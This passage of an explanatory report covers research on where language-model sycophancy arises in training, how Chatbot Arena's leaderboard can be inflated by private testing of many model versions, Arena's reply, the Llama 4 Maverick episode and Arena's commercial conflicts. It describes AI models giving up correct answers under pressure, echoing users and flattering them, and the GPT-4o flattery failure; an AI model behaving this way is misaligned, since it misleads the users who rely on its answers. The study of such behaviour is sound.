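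*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against blaming preferences for sycophancy. The study used three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published a copy from every stage of training. A model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then learns from preferences. The researchers tested each copy for three kinds of sycophancy: giving up correct answers under pressure, echoing the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image.

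After the imitation stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. By contrast, the imitation stage raised scores on the self-image test by 27 to 35 points.

So a developer that stopped using votes could still end up with a sycophantic model because it had chosen flattering example answers. But Yang and colleagues didn't test the change OpenAI made, since the three models hadn't learned from the thumbs ratings of a live product. Both explanations could be right, with most sycophancy developing early in training and a badly weighted reward signal making it worse later.

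### When the leaderboard becomes the target

A developer can also fit a model to voters' tastes without training on their votes, by building several versions and publishing the one that scores highest. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies do this. They examined data from 2 million battles and found 27 unreleased Meta models on the site shortly before the company released Llama 4, or 43 counting the leaderboard for image questions. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. Companies didn't have to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

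Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. This gave them a motive to complain and the means to run tests on the site.

The researchers also objected to how Arena shared its data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt sent to that model, so developers whose models appear in more battles get more data. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%.

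To test how useful the data were for training, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
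|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies' win rate rose by 112%, while their general knowledge declined slightly. They had become better at the kinds of prompts that Arena's visitors send. In addition, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

If a developer entered 27 identical copies of a model and each received 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance alone would give each score a standard error of about 11 points on Arena's scale. The average score would be about right, but the highest would typically be two standard errors above it, so a developer that published only the highest would gain about 22 points without improving the model.

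| Identical copies tested | Standard errors by which the best exceeds the average | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena without telling the site that they were identical. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

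New votes remove this kind of luck. If the published copy collects another 9,000 votes and the site counts all 10,000, the 22-point gain shrinks to about two. If the site discards the votes from before the release, the gain disappears at once.

Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059. If voters truly preferred the higher-scoring version, its advantage would last. Such preferences matter more for safety than luck does, because picking the most popular of 27 versions selects for whatever voters like. The chosen version may be the one that refuses least or agrees most readily, even if nobody at the company intended either.

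### Arena's reply

Arena published a reply that disputed most of the paper's claims.

| Criticism | Arena's reply | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing can add about 100 points | The simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fades with new votes | Largely right about luck, but lasting differences between versions don't fade |
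| Identical copies got different scores | Their confidence intervals overlap | True, but a developer can still publish the luckier score |
| Large companies got special treatment under an unstated policy | The policy has been public since March 2024, and any developer can test models if there is capacity. Cohere had tested nine in 2025 | Equal permission still favours companies with many versions to test |
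| Open models get a small share of the data | Their share is 40.9%, not 8.8% | Mostly a matter of definition: the paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6% |
| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, not live voting | Right, though the test was designed to track Arena's rankings |
| Large companies' models appear more often | The site shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience | A reasonable motive, but it still gives those companies more data |

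The paper's estimates of the gain from private testing conflict. Its summary of the simulation gives about 100 points for 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. More versions should produce a larger gain, so at least one figure must be wrong. The method used for the table of identical copies gives about 14 points for 50 copies with 3,000 votes each, which is close to Arena's figure of 11.

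Arena promised to state that developers may test several versions and to mark the models it had retired. It also said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

Under the current rules, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), any model that was tested anonymously before its release now has a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive. There is also a public list of retired models. But developers can still withdraw an unreleased model, and Arena reports the results of these tests to them privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time, but the policy includes neither measure.

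### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Arena's leaderboard was not the one Meta had released to the public. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena described the tested version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference." Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules didn't match what Arena expected of developers. Arena then published more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could judge the answers, added the public version to the site and updated its policies.

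Under the 2026 policy, a developer that wants a public score before its model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. This protects people who choose a model by its rank, but a developer can still tune both versions to please voters. The score would then be accurate, and customers would get the tuned model.

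### Deciding whether to release a model

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena, which gives each model an anonymous label and collects at least 1,000 votes. Arena then uses software to remove personal information and gives the developer the results and conversation data. Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for example, first appeared on the site under the codename "Nano-Banana." Arena says it had hosted more than 300 pre-release tests by April 2025.

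This is a good way to find out whether people will like a model more than its rivals. It's a weak safety test, since only about 30 of 1,000 votes would concern risky prompts. The conversations are more useful than the votes, because the developer's staff can read those 30 and look for dangerous answers. The test also exposes visitors to an unfinished product. Arena's policy doesn't require an unreleased model to pass a safety test first, so a parent asking about a fever could get dosing advice from a model that its developer is still checking.

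It is unclear whether any developer's published safety report relies on votes from a public site. The release process OpenAI described in its second account of the GPT-4o episode did not include public leaderboards. Its safety evaluations, which can block a launch, focused mostly on malicious users but also covered subjects such as suicide and health. Internal experts tried each model, and red teams attacked the more advanced ones. ChatGPT users' ratings entered the process in the A/B test, after the safety checks. OpenAI reports its safety testing for major launches in public system cards.

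Keeping popularity out of the safety evaluations makes sense, but it didn't prevent the GPT-4o failure. Those evaluations didn't test for flattery, and OpenAI let users' approval override expert testers' doubts.

### Paid by the companies it ranks

In September 2025, LMArena began selling evaluations based on its visitors' feedback, with samples of the data and guaranteed delivery times. Its customers include AI developers, and in January 2026 it named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies using its evaluations to improve their models. Sales were then running at $30 million a year. By June the annual rate had reached $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). UA.News reported that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October.

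Arena's paid service raises the concern that it might favour its customers. TechCrunch asked the founders in a March 2026 podcast whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was a conflict of interest. When LMArena announced the service, it had promised to evaluate every model by the same method regardless of commercial interest. It also promised to keep the leaderboard free, reserve a sizable share of battles for public and open-source models, and offer flexible prices to nonprofits.

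*The Leaderboard Illusion* criticizes Arena but doesn't accuse it of altering votes for a customer. Arena publishes the code that calculates the scores but only part of its data, so outsiders can't recalculate the full leaderboard.

Paying customers could gain an advantage even if Arena counts every vote fairly, because they are buying detailed information about what voters like, which helps them build models that voters will rank higher. Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, said it competes "for the same dollar" as companies such as Scale AI, which help developers refine their models during training. The Next Web also reports that customers pay according to how much they use. If that includes tests of unreleased models, Arena earns more when developers test more versions, so a strict limit on the number of versions would cost it money.

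The conflict is more serious for safety rankings. When Arena announced its October funding, it said the world needed a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use, and that it was taking on this role, according to the Chinese report *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元* (IT之家). Several OpenAI models were near the top of its first Alignment Index, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. Those positions may well be deserved, but they depend on how Arena labels private records of agents' work, which give outsiders even less to check than votes do. Arena could let researchers with no financial stake relabel a random sample of sessions, with the developers' names hidden, and publish the error rate for each developer.
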